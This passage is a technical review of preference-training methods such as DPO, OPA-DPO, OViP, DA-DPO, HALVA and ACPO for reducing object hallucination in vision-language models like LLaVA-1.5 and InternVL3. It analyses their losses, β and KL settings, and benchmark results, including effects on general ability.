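- **Inserting errors into a correct answer**, as for POVID and HALVA. Training makes the inserted errors less likely, but the model may rarely make those errors anyway.
- **Correcting the model's own answer**, as for RLHF-V and HA-DPO. The rejected answer contains the model's real mistakes, but the model might almost never write the correction.
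- **Ranking answers that the model sampled**, as for RLAIF-V. The model could have written either answer, but the chosen one may also contain hallucinations, which training then reinforces.

In tests of the released 7B models on Object HalBench, RLAIF-V invented objects in 16.0 per cent of its answers, compared with 50.7 for POVID, 54.0 for HA-DPO and 55.7 for the base model. The paper that reports these tests attributes the lower rate to RLAIF-V's use of the model's own answers, but RLAIF-V also went through four rounds of training.

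### OPA-DPO: fine-tuning on the corrections first

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO cannot easily teach a model a correction that it would hardly ever write. Their starting point is the definition of the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y|x)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

If the reference model's probability for an answer approaches zero while the trained model's stays at a fixed positive value, the KL divergence between the two models grows without limit. The objective behind DPO penalises this divergence, so the paper concludes that the trained model can never learn such an answer.

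In practice the barrier is finite, because a language model never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Liu and colleagues' OViP paper reports an average log-probability of −0.90 per token for LLaVA-1.5-7B's own answers and −1.23 for answers from an existing dataset. For 100-token answers, the totals would be −90 and −123, a difference of 33. The ideal solution of the DPO objective multiplies each probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so at β = 0.1 the dataset answer becomes as likely as the model's own once its reward is 3.3 higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a judge would then prefer the dataset answer 96 per cent of the time, which is plausible if that answer is correct and the model's own is hallucinated.

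Yang and colleagues' second argument, about the gradient, is stronger. When the gap between the log-ratios reaches 20, a pair's weight in the gradient has fallen to 0.12, but the dataset answer in this example needs a gap of 33 to catch up. DPO can also widen the gap just by making the rejected answer less likely.

The remedy is to make the model likely to produce the corrections before DPO begins. LLaVA-1.5 answers 4,800 questions from the RLAIF-V data, and GPT-4V scores each sentence and rewrites the wrong ones with as few changes as possible. The model then goes through two passes of ordinary fine-tuning on these corrections and on the preferred answers already in the RLAIF-V data. The fine-tuned model becomes the reference model for four passes of DPO, which train the model to prefer both the corrections and the RLAIF-V preferred answers to its original answers. The loss also includes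 mDPO's image and anchor terms, and β is 0.1.

Yang and colleagues call the data on-policy after this step because the model now assigns the corrections a reasonable probability. But GPT-4V wrote the changes, so the chosen answers are still off-policy by the usual definition, which depends on which model wrote them.

The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B separate the two stages:

| Training | AMBER: hallucination rate (%) | AMBER: coverage (%) | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object (%) | POPE adversarial: accuracy (%) |
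|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 51.6 | 55.67 | 84.93 |
| DPO stage only | 22.6 | 48.0 | 23.00 | – |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.2 | 52.8 | 28.00 | 82.53 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 11.6 | 47.9 | 13.00 | 82.60 |

The combination worked best, but the DPO stage alone more than halved the share of Object HalBench answers with an invented object. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that low-probability corrections make effective learning "nearly impossible". DPO alone barely changed the probability of 200 heavily corrected answers, so the model probably learned mainly to avoid its own mistakes.

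Fine-tuning accounts for the whole drop in POPE accuracy at 7B. At 13B, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 85.50 to 83.60 per cent, and DPO lowered it further to 82.63. These drops could matter for MME, whose questions are similar. Coverage rose slightly with fine-tuning and fell during DPO.

Fine-tuning also moved the model much further from the base model than DPO did. On the 200 corrected answers, the average KL divergence from the base model was 0.039 per token after DPO alone, 0.276 after fine-tuning and 0.371 after both stages. If KL divergence predicts forgetting here, as it did in the experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, fine-tuning is more likely to be the source of any loss of general ability. However, fine-tuning used a peak learning rate 20 times that of DPO, so the low divergence after DPO may reflect small updates rather than a limit on what DPO can learn.

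The paper's only general benchmark is a version of LLaVA-Bench, reported in the appendix. The 7B model's score rose from 83.0 to 83.2, and the 13B model's from 82.9 to 85.5. For the 7B model, description improved by 5.1 points, while conversation and reasoning each fell by about 2. The test is too imprecise for changes this small to show a gain or a loss.

### OViP: new pairs throughout training

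OViP creates its pairs while the model trains. The model writes 16 answers to a question, and Qwen-2.5-7B, which sees a reference answer but not the image, scores each from 0 to 10. Two answers form a pair if the better one scores at least 6, the worse one at most 4, and

$$|r^+-r^-|>\max(3,\,2\sigma_r),$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the 16 scores. If that is 2, scores of 8 and 3 qualify but scores of 7 and 3 do not. When the model produces no good answer, the reference answer takes the place of the chosen one, so the data are mostly but not entirely on-policy.

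A language model then describes a picture that would fit the rejected answer, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev draws it. If the rejected answer wrongly mentioned egg in a sandwich, the generated picture would show a sandwich with egg. An added loss term trains the vision-language model to assign the chosen answer a higher probability when given the real photograph than when given the generated picture.

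That term also contains the answer's probability without any image, but this part cancels when all the β values are 0.1, as they are in the paper. The remaining term is mDPO's image term with a generated picture instead of a cropped one. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list the versions with and without the extra part as separate losses, with MMHal-Bench scores of 2.35 and 2.17. If both runs used the default settings, the 0.18 difference is variation between runs.

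The main comparison covers several methods, each used to train LLaVA-1.5 on 8,730 examples that the OPA-DPO team had also used. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for its group. The total change is the sum of the changes on TextVQA, MMStar, RealWorldQA and CV-Bench. The table's last two columns are for the 7B model.

| Training | Source of the answers | Total change, 7B | Total change, 13B | Object HalBench: answers with an invented object (%) | AMBER: coverage (%) |
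|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 51.38 | 50.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Dataset | −8.07 | −1.24 | 20.60 | 50.6 |
| DPO | Dataset | −3.86 | +0.12 | 26.60 | 48.9 |
| mDPO | Dataset | −3.05 | −1.12 | 25.45 | 48.6 |
| Iterative DPO | Dataset, then model | −2.98 | – | 27.11 | 48.7 |
| GRPO, two passes | Model | −3.83 | −1.48 | 34.98 | 51.2 |
| OViP | Mostly model | +0.88 | +0.85 | 33.22 | 51.1 |
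| OViP, two passes | Mostly model | −1.01 | +2.02 | 29.54 | 51.6 |

Only supervised fine-tuning at 7B changes this total by more than the sampling-error threshold of about 4.9 points. OViP scores 4.74 points higher than DPO at 7B, just below that threshold. At 13B its lead shrinks to 0.73 points because DPO caused no measurable loss at that size.

The GRPO result is the clearest evidence that training a model on its own answers doesn't always protect its general ability. GRPO used only answers the model had sampled, yet at 7B the model lost as much general ability as it did when trained with DPO on stored answers. OViP preserved general ability better, but after one training pass it had also reduced hallucination less than DPO had, so some of its advantage may come from changing the model less.

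Liu and colleagues also compared answers sampled before training with answers sampled during it. The same model wrote both sets, so the difference was whether the answers kept up with the model as it changed. They measured the results with an index of five hallucination benchmarks:

$$\mathrm{HRI}=2\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{a_i-a_i^{\mathrm{base}}}{a_i^{\mathrm{ref}}-a_i^{\mathrm{base}}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the trained model's score on benchmark $i$. The reference scores come from the 7B OViP model after two passes, so its index is exactly 10. Sampling answers during training raised the index by at least 4 points with either the DPO loss or the OViP loss. Coverage stayed above 50 per cent even with DPO. Models trained with the two apparently identical losses differed by less than half a point on a similar index, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gain. But LLaVA-Bench is the only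 general benchmark in the index, so the comparison does not establish whether sampling answers during training also preserves skills such as reading and counting.

### Replacing only the chosen answer

A cleaner test keeps the questions and rejected answers the same and changes only who wrote the chosen ones. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (December 2025) includes such a test. The better of two ranked answers may still contain an error, and the paper's method is designed to avoid this. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-7B to classify a whole answer as hallucinated or not, with a reference answer as a guide. LLaVA-1.5 writes five answers per question. The one with the lowest estimated probability of hallucination becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the highest becomes the rejected answer. The researchers drop the question if all five probabilities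 are on the same side of 50 per cent.

The researchers first trained the 7B model for one round with reference answers as the chosen ones, after which 48.67 per cent of its Object HalBench answers still contained an invented object. A second round of standard DPO on the model's own answers reduced this to 13.67 per cent and gave an MMHal-Bench score of 2.86. When the second round used reference answers as the chosen ones instead, the results were 24.33 per cent and 2.40.

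The paper explains this with a proof that training on one word cannot help any other correct word overtake the model's most probable hallucinated word. The proof does not cover the word being trained on, which is usually the correct one. It therefore does not establish that off-policy corrections fail, and the experiment is better evidence.

The full method, which also gives more weight to pairs the model finds uncertain, did not noticeably lower MMBench scores. The 7B model gained 1.11 points on the English version and 0.60 on the Chinese one. The 13B model gained 1.36 points on the English version and lost 0.26 on the Chinese one. All four changes are within sampling error. The researchers give no MMBench scores for the run with reference answers, so there is no way to tell whether the source of the answers accounts for these results.

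Two studies from 2026 show that the benefit depends on how the pairs are made. In *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (Lim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B corrected its own answers after other models had identified the errors. Training on 5,200 of the resulting pairs reduced the share of Object HalBench answers with an invented object from 51.4 to 12.2 per cent, while the same number of pairs with answers from GPT-4V reduced it only to 38.4 per cent. But the self-corrected pairs also lowered coverage on AMBER from 50.5 to 40.8 per cent, so part of the improvement came from mentioning fewer objects.

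*Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2026) reports no consistent advantage in training a model on its own answers rather than stored ones. Answers were labelled chosen or rejected according to how many of the internal features they activate are also active for the image. With these labels, LLaVA-1.5-7B invented objects in 18.67 per cent of its Object HalBench answers after training on VLFeedback's stored answers, and in 23.00 per cent after training on its own. InternVL3-8B, a newer model, did slightly better with its own answers (19.33 per cent against 21.00).

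The advantage of training LLaVA-1.5-7B on its own answers was in coverage, which fell from 51.8 to 51.0 per cent, compared with 48.0 per cent after training on stored answers. Liang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to smaller differences in length between the chosen and rejected answers. But when a language-model judge labelled the stored answers, training on them raised coverage to 54.3 per cent. Much of the effect therefore depends on which answers the labels favour, even when the same models wrote them.

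### Fine-tuning, the image term and repeated passes

OPA-DPO's released 7B model lost 11.82 points in total on OViP's four general tests. The source of its training answers is only one possible cause. In Liu and colleagues' run, supervised fine-tuning on much the same data lowered the 7B model's total by 8.07 points, so OPA-DPO's first stage could explain most of the loss. That explanation fails at 13B, where fine-tuning lowered the total by 1.24 points and the released OPA-DPO model lost 15.25. The two teams may have fine-tuned at very different learning rates, and Liu and colleagues tested the released weights in a converted copy of LLaVA-1.5, which could have lowered the scores. Measuring how much of the loss came from fine-tuning would require general scores for OPA-DPO's model after that stage but before DPO.

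The image term seems to matter less for general scores. Adding mDPO's extra terms to DPO improved the total by 0.81 points at 7B and worsened it by 1.24 at 13B. OViP's three kinds of contrasting image also gave similar results at 7B:

| Contrasting image | Total change, four general tests | Hallucination index |
|---|---|---|
| Random crop | +0.34 | 9.76 |
| Generated from descriptions unrelated to the model's errors | −0.88 | 9.23 |
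| Generated from the model's own errors | +1.44 | 10.88 |

The largest difference in general scores is 2.32 points over four tests, well within sampling error. Random crops did nearly as well as generated images, which required two extra GPUs to produce.

The image term had a clearer effect on OPA-DPO's output. Without it, 15.7 per cent of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions repeated endlessly, compared with 0.6 per cent for the full method. With the term at five times its normal weight, 20.8 per cent did. Such repetition would lower scores on free-text benchmarks but might not affect tests that need only a letter or a word.

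Further passes through the data had no consistent effect on general scores. Between the first and second pass, OViP's total fell by 1.89 points for the 7B model and rose by 1.17 for the 13B model. On the hallucination index, methods that reused stored answers got worse in later rounds, while those that sampled new answers kept improving. OPA-DPO's four passes of DPO over stored pairs may therefore have contributed to its losses on general benchmarks, but nobody has reported its general scores after each pass.

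### A large loss with self-corrected answers

Lim and colleagues trained their models with one pass of plain DPO at β = 0.1 on answers the model had corrected itself, with no separate fine-tuning stage and no image term. The 7B model's MME perception score rose from 1455.7 to 1491.1, a gain within sampling error. The 13B model's score fell from 1528.0 to 1363.6, a larger drop than any MME perception loss reported for the other methods. The 13B result suggests that the source of the answers is not enough to protect general ability.

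The 13B model's score for reading text fell from 132.5 to 72.5, slightly below the 75 expected from random answers. Its score for celebrities fell by 40.8 points and its score for artworks by 22.5. Lim and colleagues suggest that the model became more cautious and relied less on outside knowledge. That fits the drops for celebrities and artworks, but reading a sign requires little outside knowledge, and the score for landmarks, which depends on such knowledge, rose by 11.5 points. A general shift towards answering "no" could also have lowered the scores.

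SENTINEL, another method that learns from the model's own answers, lowered the 13B model's perception score by only 7.6 points in the same evaluation. Self-written data therefore does not always cause the large loss, which may come from how the 13B model rewrote its answers.

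## Experiments on KL strength and the form of the loss

The largest losses on general benchmarks come from models trained on BPO, a dataset of about 180,000 preference pairs. Qiu and colleagues tried to reduce these losses with DA-DPO, which sets β separately for each pair. DA-DPO recovered most of the GQA and SEED-Bench accuracy that the released BPO model had lost, but none of the MME perception points. Plain DPO with a larger β for all pairs also recovered most of the GQA accuracy, so setting β separately for each pair can account for at most part of DA-DPO's improvement.

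### Losses on three datasets and three base models

A model wrote some of BPO's rejected answers from a weakened version of the image, and a language model made the others by inserting errors into good answers. The "DPO" row for LLaVA-1.5-7B on BPO below uses the weights that BPO's developers released. Qiu and colleagues trained the other models themselves, using 10,000 pairs for VLFeedback and 10,000 for LLaVA-RLHF. LLaVA-OneVision is newer and stronger than LLaVA-1.5.

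| Base model | Training | LLaVA-Bench | GQA | SEED-Bench, images | MME perception | MME cognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 63.8 | 62.0 | 66.1 | 1510.7 | 307.5 |
| | BPO, DPO | 70.5 | 45.3 | 57.8 | 1409.4 | 315.0 |
| | BPO, DA-DPO | 75.4 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1406.6 | 323.2 |
| | VLFeedback, DPO | 72.1 | 59.8 | 63.5 | 1368.5 | 294.2 |
| | VLFeedback, DA-DPO | 73.0 | 60.3 | 65.0 | 1422.7 | 297.1 |
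| | LLaVA-RLHF, DPO | 68.7 | 60.7 | 64.5 | 1415.9 | 343.9 |
| | LLaVA-RLHF, DA-DPO | 71.3 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 1464.1 | 301.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 71.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 1496.7 | 308.9 |
| | BPO, DPO | 74.1 | 60.9 | 53.5 | 1450.6 | 276.4 |
| | BPO, DA-DPO | 74.5 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 1474.2 | 276.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | None | 80.0 | 59.6 | 75.8 | 1580.4 | 406.4 |
| | BPO, DPO | 72.9 | 55.0 | 73.7 | 1545.4 | 364.6 |
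| | BPO, DA-DPO | 73.7 | 59.2 | 75.6 | 1551.4 | 381.8 |

The released model's 16.7-point loss on GQA is unusually large even within this study. The plain DPO models that Qiu and colleagues trained for this table lost between 1.3 and 4.6 points on GQA. One of them, the 13B model, lost more on SEED-Bench, where its score fell by 14.0 points.

MME perception fell by 95 to 142 points in all three DPO-trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Part of that drop may come from a difference in evaluators, because the 7B base score may be copied from the LLaVA-1.5 paper. For the 13B base model, Qiu and colleagues list 1496.7, whereas Sarkar and colleagues measured 1530.1. If the DA-DPO evaluation also scores the 7B model about 33 points low, the true losses would be roughly 60 to 110 points, still at or above the 60-point threshold for sampling error. Comparisons among the trained models do not depend on the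 base score.

LLaVA-Bench scores rose for both sizes of LLaVA-1.5 but fell by 7.1 points for LLaVA-OneVision. Coverage on AMBER also rose for LLaVA-1.5-7B and fell for LLaVA-OneVision, from 74.8 to 66.5 per cent. This may be because BPO's chosen answers are more detailed than LLaVA-1.5's own answers but less detailed than LLaVA-OneVision's. The Apple team's results on LLaVA-1.6 are consistent with this explanation.

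### How DA-DPO sets β for each pair

Qiu and colleagues blame the losses on overfitting to easy pairs, in which the hallucinated answer is obvious. DA-DPO therefore gives easy pairs a larger β. It first measures how easy each pair is, using two existing models without further training:

1. CLIP, which rates how well a text matches an image, scores both answers. The gap $c_g$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's.
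2. LLaVA-1.5-7B computes the log-probability of both answers, given the image and question. The gap $m_g$ is again chosen minus rejected.
3. The method subtracts the dataset's average from each gap, divides by its standard deviation, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 with the normal distribution function Φ.
4. A weighted average of the two numbers, plus 1, gives the factor that multiplies β.

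In symbols, with $w$ as CLIP's share of the weight,

$$k=1+w\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{c_g-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}\right)+(1-w)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_g-\mu_m}{\sigma_m}\right),\qquad \mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(k\,[\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)]\big).$$

The weight $w$ depends on how often each scorer ranks the chosen answer above the rejected one. On BPO, CLIP gets 89 per cent of caption pairs right, compared with 51 per cent for LLaVA. On general questions about images, LLaVA gets 85 per cent right, compared with 59 per cent for CLIP. CLIP is more accurate overall, and its share is 53 per cent.

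For a pair whose CLIP gap is one standard deviation above average and whose LLaVA gap is average, Φ gives 0.84 and 0.50, so $k$ is about 1.68. This raises β from its base setting of 0.2 to an effective 0.34. LLaVA's log-probability is a sum over all the words in an answer, so a pair can also count as easy just because its rejected answer is longer.

Qiu and colleagues describe this as giving less weight to easy pairs, but that is true only later in training. β also multiplies the gradient, so at the first step a pair with a β of 0.4 gets twice the weight of a pair with a β of 0.2. The weights become equal when the gap between the log-ratios reaches about 4.4. At a gap of 20, the pair with the larger β gets about 1/27 of the other pair's weight. DA-DPO thus separates easy pairs quickly and then trains on them very little.

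A simpler way to reduce the influence of easy pairs is to delete them. Qiu and colleagues removed 10, 25 or 50 per cent of the easy pairs from BPO and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with plain DPO on the rest. The resulting models scored 53.4, 53.3 and 56.3 on GQA, and 50.3, 51.1 and 52.2 on SEED-Bench. All three scored higher than the released model on GQA and lower on SEED-Bench. Qiu and colleagues argue that deletion also discards useful data. That may be true, but if easy pairs were the main cause of the SEED-Bench loss, removing half of them should have helped more.

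They also sorted the data into quarters by difficulty and trained a separate model on each. If their explanation is right, the model trained on the easiest quarter should lose the most on general benchmarks. They reported only hallucination benchmarks for these models, so their results don't show whether it did.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models* that easy rejected answers keep large, misaligned gradients even when their loss is negligible. In the DPO formula, a pair's weight in the gradient shrinks about as fast as its loss, so a pair with a loss of 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01. Its gradient can stay large only if the answers' log-probabilities are extremely sensitive to the model's parameters.

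### Plain DPO with a larger β

DA-DPO varies β across pairs and also raises its average. If the gaps roughly follow a normal distribution, Φ spreads them evenly between 0 and 1, and the average multiplier on β is about 1.5. With a base β of 0.2, the effective values range from 0.2 to 0.4 and average about 0.3. The main comparison is with DPO at a β of 0.1, so the improvement could come from a tighter constraint on every pair, regardless of difficulty.

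Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes the scale of β, and they include the necessary control in an appendix. The first row below matches the released model's scores, except for a difference of 0.1 on SEED-Bench. All rows are for LLaVA-1.5-7B on BPO, and the average β values for DA-DPO are estimates.

| Method | β setting | Average β | GQA | SEED-Bench, images | MME perception | MME cognition | AMBER: hallucination rate (%) |
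|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (released) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 45.3 | 57.7 | 1409.4 | 315.0 | 35.7 |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.2 | 58.5 | 47.9 | 1369.1 | 299.6 | 30.0 |
| DPO | 0.3 | 0.3 | 56.8 | 54.7 | 1387.1 | 310.7 | 29.4 |
| DPO | 0.4 | 0.4 | 58.9 | 55.4 | 1402.4 | 312.3 | 30.8 |
| DA-DPO | 0.1 | 0.15 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 1398.2 | 312.8 | 32.5 |
| DA-DPO | 0.2 | 0.3 | 59.8 | 64.8 | 1406.6 | 323.2 | 28.0 |
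| DA-DPO | 0.3 | 0.45 | 56.4 | 58.4 | 1414.2 | 315.6 | 25.8 |
| DA-DPO | 0.4 | 0.6 | 58.4 | 62.2 | 1378.2 | 306.9 | 28.4 |

The fairest comparison is between DA-DPO at 0.2 and plain DPO at 0.3, which have about the same average β. On GQA, DA-DPO scores 3.0 points higher than plain DPO and 14.5 points higher than the released model, so plain DPO with a larger β accounts for about four fifths of the recovery. That share may not be an effect of β, because a different team trained the released model. Qiu and colleagues did not train their own plain DPO model at β = 0.1, which they would need to separate the effect of β from other differences between the training runs.

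On SEED-Bench, by contrast, plain DPO at 0.3 scored 54.7, lower than the released model, while DA-DPO scored 64.8. All four DA-DPO models beat all three plain DPO models that the same team trained. If the weighting made no difference, the chance of that ordering would be 1 in 35. DA-DPO models with other scorers and other values of $w$ also scored above 55.4, the best plain DPO score.

The size of the advantage is much less certain than its direction. Raising DA-DPO's setting from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the SEED-Bench score by 6.4 points, and raising it further to 0.4 increased the score by 3.8. Replacing CLIP with a larger model of the same kind lowered the score from 64.8 to 56.2, but also replacing LLaVA-1.5 with LLaVA-OneVision raised it to 65.5. The method doesn't explain these jumps, and they are far above the 0.8-point threshold for sampling error. Two otherwise identical training runs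 might therefore differ by several points. The team repeated its reward measurements with three random seeds, but the benchmark tables give only one score per setting.

The model with the larger drop on GQA also had the smaller drop on SEED-Bench. The released model lost 16.7 points on GQA and 8.3 on SEED-Bench, whereas plain DPO at 0.2 lost 3.5 and 18.2. A general loss of visual ability should lower both scores in both models, but a change in answer format could affect one test without the other. For example, a model that starts writing out the option's text would fail many SEED-Bench questions while its GQA answers stayed the same.

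Neither a larger β nor the weighting restored the MME perception score. The seven models that Qiu and colleagues trained on the full BPO data scored between 1369 and 1414. Worse performance on simple questions about whether an object is present can't explain the drop, because DA-DPO's F1 score on POPE was 85.9, compared with 85.8 for the base model. The paper doesn't report scores for MME's subtasks, which would narrow down the cause.

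In the three plain DPO runs, a larger β went with better SEED-Bench and MME scores, as the theory predicts, while the hallucination rate on AMBER hardly changed. But the MME changes, 33 points in perception and 13 in cognition, are within sampling error, and GQA shows no trend. In the CHAIR-DPO study, the other one to vary β and report general scores, LLaVA-MORE's MME perception score fell by about the same amount at all three settings. Similarly, a stronger KL penalty failed to restore some of InstructGPT's language scores.

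Researchers could test whether difficulty matters by randomly reassigning DA-DPO's factors among the pairs. This would keep average β and its spread the same and remove only the link to difficulty. Running each version with several seeds would show how much of the difference is noise. The experiment should also keep the learning rate and number of passes fixed, as Qiu and colleagues did.

### HALVA's phrase-level loss and explicit KL term

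DPO limits the model's drift from the reference model only indirectly, through β. Sarkar and colleagues instead measure this drift and add it to HALVA's loss. They also limit the preference part of the loss to the words that differ between the paired responses.

Suppose the correct answer is "A young man in a white shirt" and the hallucinated one is "A young woman in a black dress". The method compares "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress", and ignores the rest. For $N$ such phrases,

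$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{P(c_i)}{P(c_i)+P(h_i)}.$$

$P(c_i)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct phrase, given the image and the preceding words of the correct answer. $P(h_i)$ is the corresponding probability for the hallucinated phrase in the hallucinated answer. The fraction equals $\sigma(\log P(c_i)-\log P(h_i))$, so each phrase contributes a DPO-style loss with β = 1 and no reference model. HALVA's loss removes one of DPO's shortcuts because it doesn't reward changes in style outside the altered phrases.

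Without a reference model, nothing in $\mathcal{L}_a$ holds the model in place. The second term does that:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\sum_{j}\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v|x_r,t_{<j})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v|x_r,t_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(v|x_r,t_{<j})},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_a+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

Here $x_r$ is an image with a question, $t$ is the correct answer, $j$ runs over the positions in that answer, and $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary. This formula follows the paper's sample code, whereas the printed equation includes only the token that occurs in the answer. The term is zero when the two models' next-token predictions match and grows as they diverge.

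Sarkar and colleagues took the questions for $\mathcal{L}_d$ from the base model's original instruction-tuning data, which covers a much wider range of tasks than the preference pairs. In principle, the KL term can therefore limit drift on tasks that the preference pairs do not cover, drift that DPO's loss cannot measure.

Sarkar and colleagues also tried using the correct answers from the preference data for $\mathcal{L}_d$ instead of the instruction-tuning data. This raised the share of image descriptions with an invented object from 41.4 to 47.4 per cent but barely changed the combined score on MME's four object subtasks (665.0 to 668.3). They did not report VQAv2 or TextVQA scores for this comparison, so it doesn't show that the wider range of tasks in the instruction-tuning data protected general ability.

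They also varied α. At 0.01, the 7B model drifted far from its starting point and sometimes broke down. When asked for a one-sentence caption for a painting, it kept repeating "a white house with a pink house". It also correctly described a man and a little girl on a couch but left out his tie and her dress, which the model trained at α = 0.4 mentioned. Values of 0.3 to 0.4 worked best for the 7B model, and above 0.4 it behaved much like the base model. The best range for the 13B model was 0.4 to 0.6. They chose 0.4 for the 7B model and 0.5 for the 13B model.

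This shows that the KL term controls drift, and that too little of it can ruin the model's writing. It gives little evidence about benchmark scores at intermediate KL strengths, because the team judged each α only by MME's object subtasks. HALVA's small gain on the general benchmark MME came entirely from those same subtasks. That gain may be partly luck, because choosing the α that does best on 240 questions tends to favour a chance high score. The team did not use VQAv2 or TextVQA to choose α, so HALVA's steady scores on them are free of this bias.

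HALVA differs from HA-DPO and the BPO model in its data, its phrase-level loss and its KL term, so its better general scores cannot be attributed to the KL term alone. Adding $\mathcal{L}_d$ to ordinary DPO on the BPO pairs would test the KL term's effect directly, ideally with GQA among the benchmarks.

### Terms that raise the chosen answer

Like HALVA's KL term, HA-DPO's auxiliary loss ties the model to its earlier instruction tuning. Its effect on general scores is unknown because the HA-DPO paper reports no run that isolates it.

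mDPO's anchor instead raises the probability of the chosen answer in the preference pair itself. Some makers of larger models use a related term. InternVL (2024) describes a recipe called Mixed Preference Optimization that adds ordinary supervised training on the preferred answers to its preference loss.

mDPO tested its anchor only on hallucination, where it helped. But on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Liu and colleagues found that the anchor increased hallucination and lowered the combined score on four general tests, whichever versions of the text and image losses they combined it with. They trained the model for one epoch on answers it had just generated. They plotted the results without giving values, so the drops in score are hard to compare with the sampling-error threshold of about 4.9 points. SymMPO's 7B model also did slightly better on MMStar without the anchor, though the difference is too small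 to be evidence on its own.

The anchor's gradient suggests a reason:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AncPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma\big(\delta-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)$$

The anchor term pushes the model in the same direction as supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answer. With δ at 0, it keeps pushing even when the chosen answer is already more likely than it was under the reference model. So the anchor prevents displacement but also moves the model further from the base model. In Liu and colleagues' main comparison, supervised fine-tuning reduced the 7B model's general ability more than DPO did. A weaker form of the same training could plausibly do some of the same harm.

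They also tried a two-way anchor, which raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Bi}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)\big)+\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

(As printed, the second term leaves out the image.) The loss has no lower limit, because it keeps falling as the rejected answer becomes less likely, and the pressure on that answer increases as it falls. This version slightly improved the general scores, although it did not reliably reduce hallucination. If heavy suppression of rejected answers were what damages general ability, it should have had the worst general scores. The result is weak evidence against displacement as the main cause, because the size of the improvement is uncertain.

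### Weakening the penalty on the rejected answer

ACPO, by Huang and colleagues, leaves the chosen answer's term alone and scales down only the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat\alpha\,\hat r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \hat\alpha=\mathrm{clamp}\!\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y_w)-\delta\,(|y_w|+|y_l|)}{\hat r(x,y_l)},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The product $\delta(|y_w|+|y_l|)$ is a target for the gap between the two rewards that grows with the combined length of the answers. The team set δ to 0.1, so the target for two 100-token answers is 20. If the chosen answer's reward is 2 and the rejected one's is −10, the gap of 12 is below the target, the fraction is 1.8, and the clamp lowers it to 1, which is plain DPO. If the rewards are 10 and −20, the gap exceeds the target and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.5, so the push against the rejected answer is half as strong as the push for the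 chosen one. In practice the team kept $\hat\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.95. The gradient computation treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant, so training cannot lower the loss by changing $\hat\alpha$.

ACPO ended training with a reward of about +10 for the chosen answers and −20 for the rejected ones, compared with +2 and −25 for DPO. It therefore separated the answers slightly more than DPO did and kept the chosen ones much more likely.

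Huang and colleagues trained the 8B and 14B versions of InternVL3 with six different losses, each time making one pass over the same 320,000 private preference pairs. Few other studies compare losses on the same data and also report general benchmark scores. SimPO uses no reference model, β-DPO adjusts β for each batch, and DPO-Shift adds a fixed offset. OCRBench v2 tests reading and locating text in images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

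| Training | MMBench, Chinese: 14B | 8B | RealWorldQA: 14B | 8B | OCRBench v2, English: 14B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 81.2 | 69.0 | 71.2 | 45.6 | 46.4 |
| DPO | 81.6 | 78.0 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 47.9 | 46.2 |
| IPO | 82.0 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 47.7 |
| SimPO | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 47.7 | 44.9 |
| β-DPO | 82.0 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 47.8 | 44.5 |
| DPO-Shift | 81.0 | 78.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
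| ACPO | 81.0 | 81.5 | 70.0 | 71.4 | 48.5 | 48.0 |

At 14B, plain DPO did little damage for ACPO to prevent. It lost 0.4 points on two of the tests and gained 2.3 on reading, perhaps because the private pairs include multiple-choice and text-reading questions with checked answers. ACPO scored 1.0 point below the base model on the Chinese MMBench and 1.0 above it on RealWorldQA, both within sampling error. On the English MMBench, ACPO scored 83.0 at 14B, the same as plain DPO, and 81.0 at 8B. On MMStar, it scored 67.0 at both sizes.

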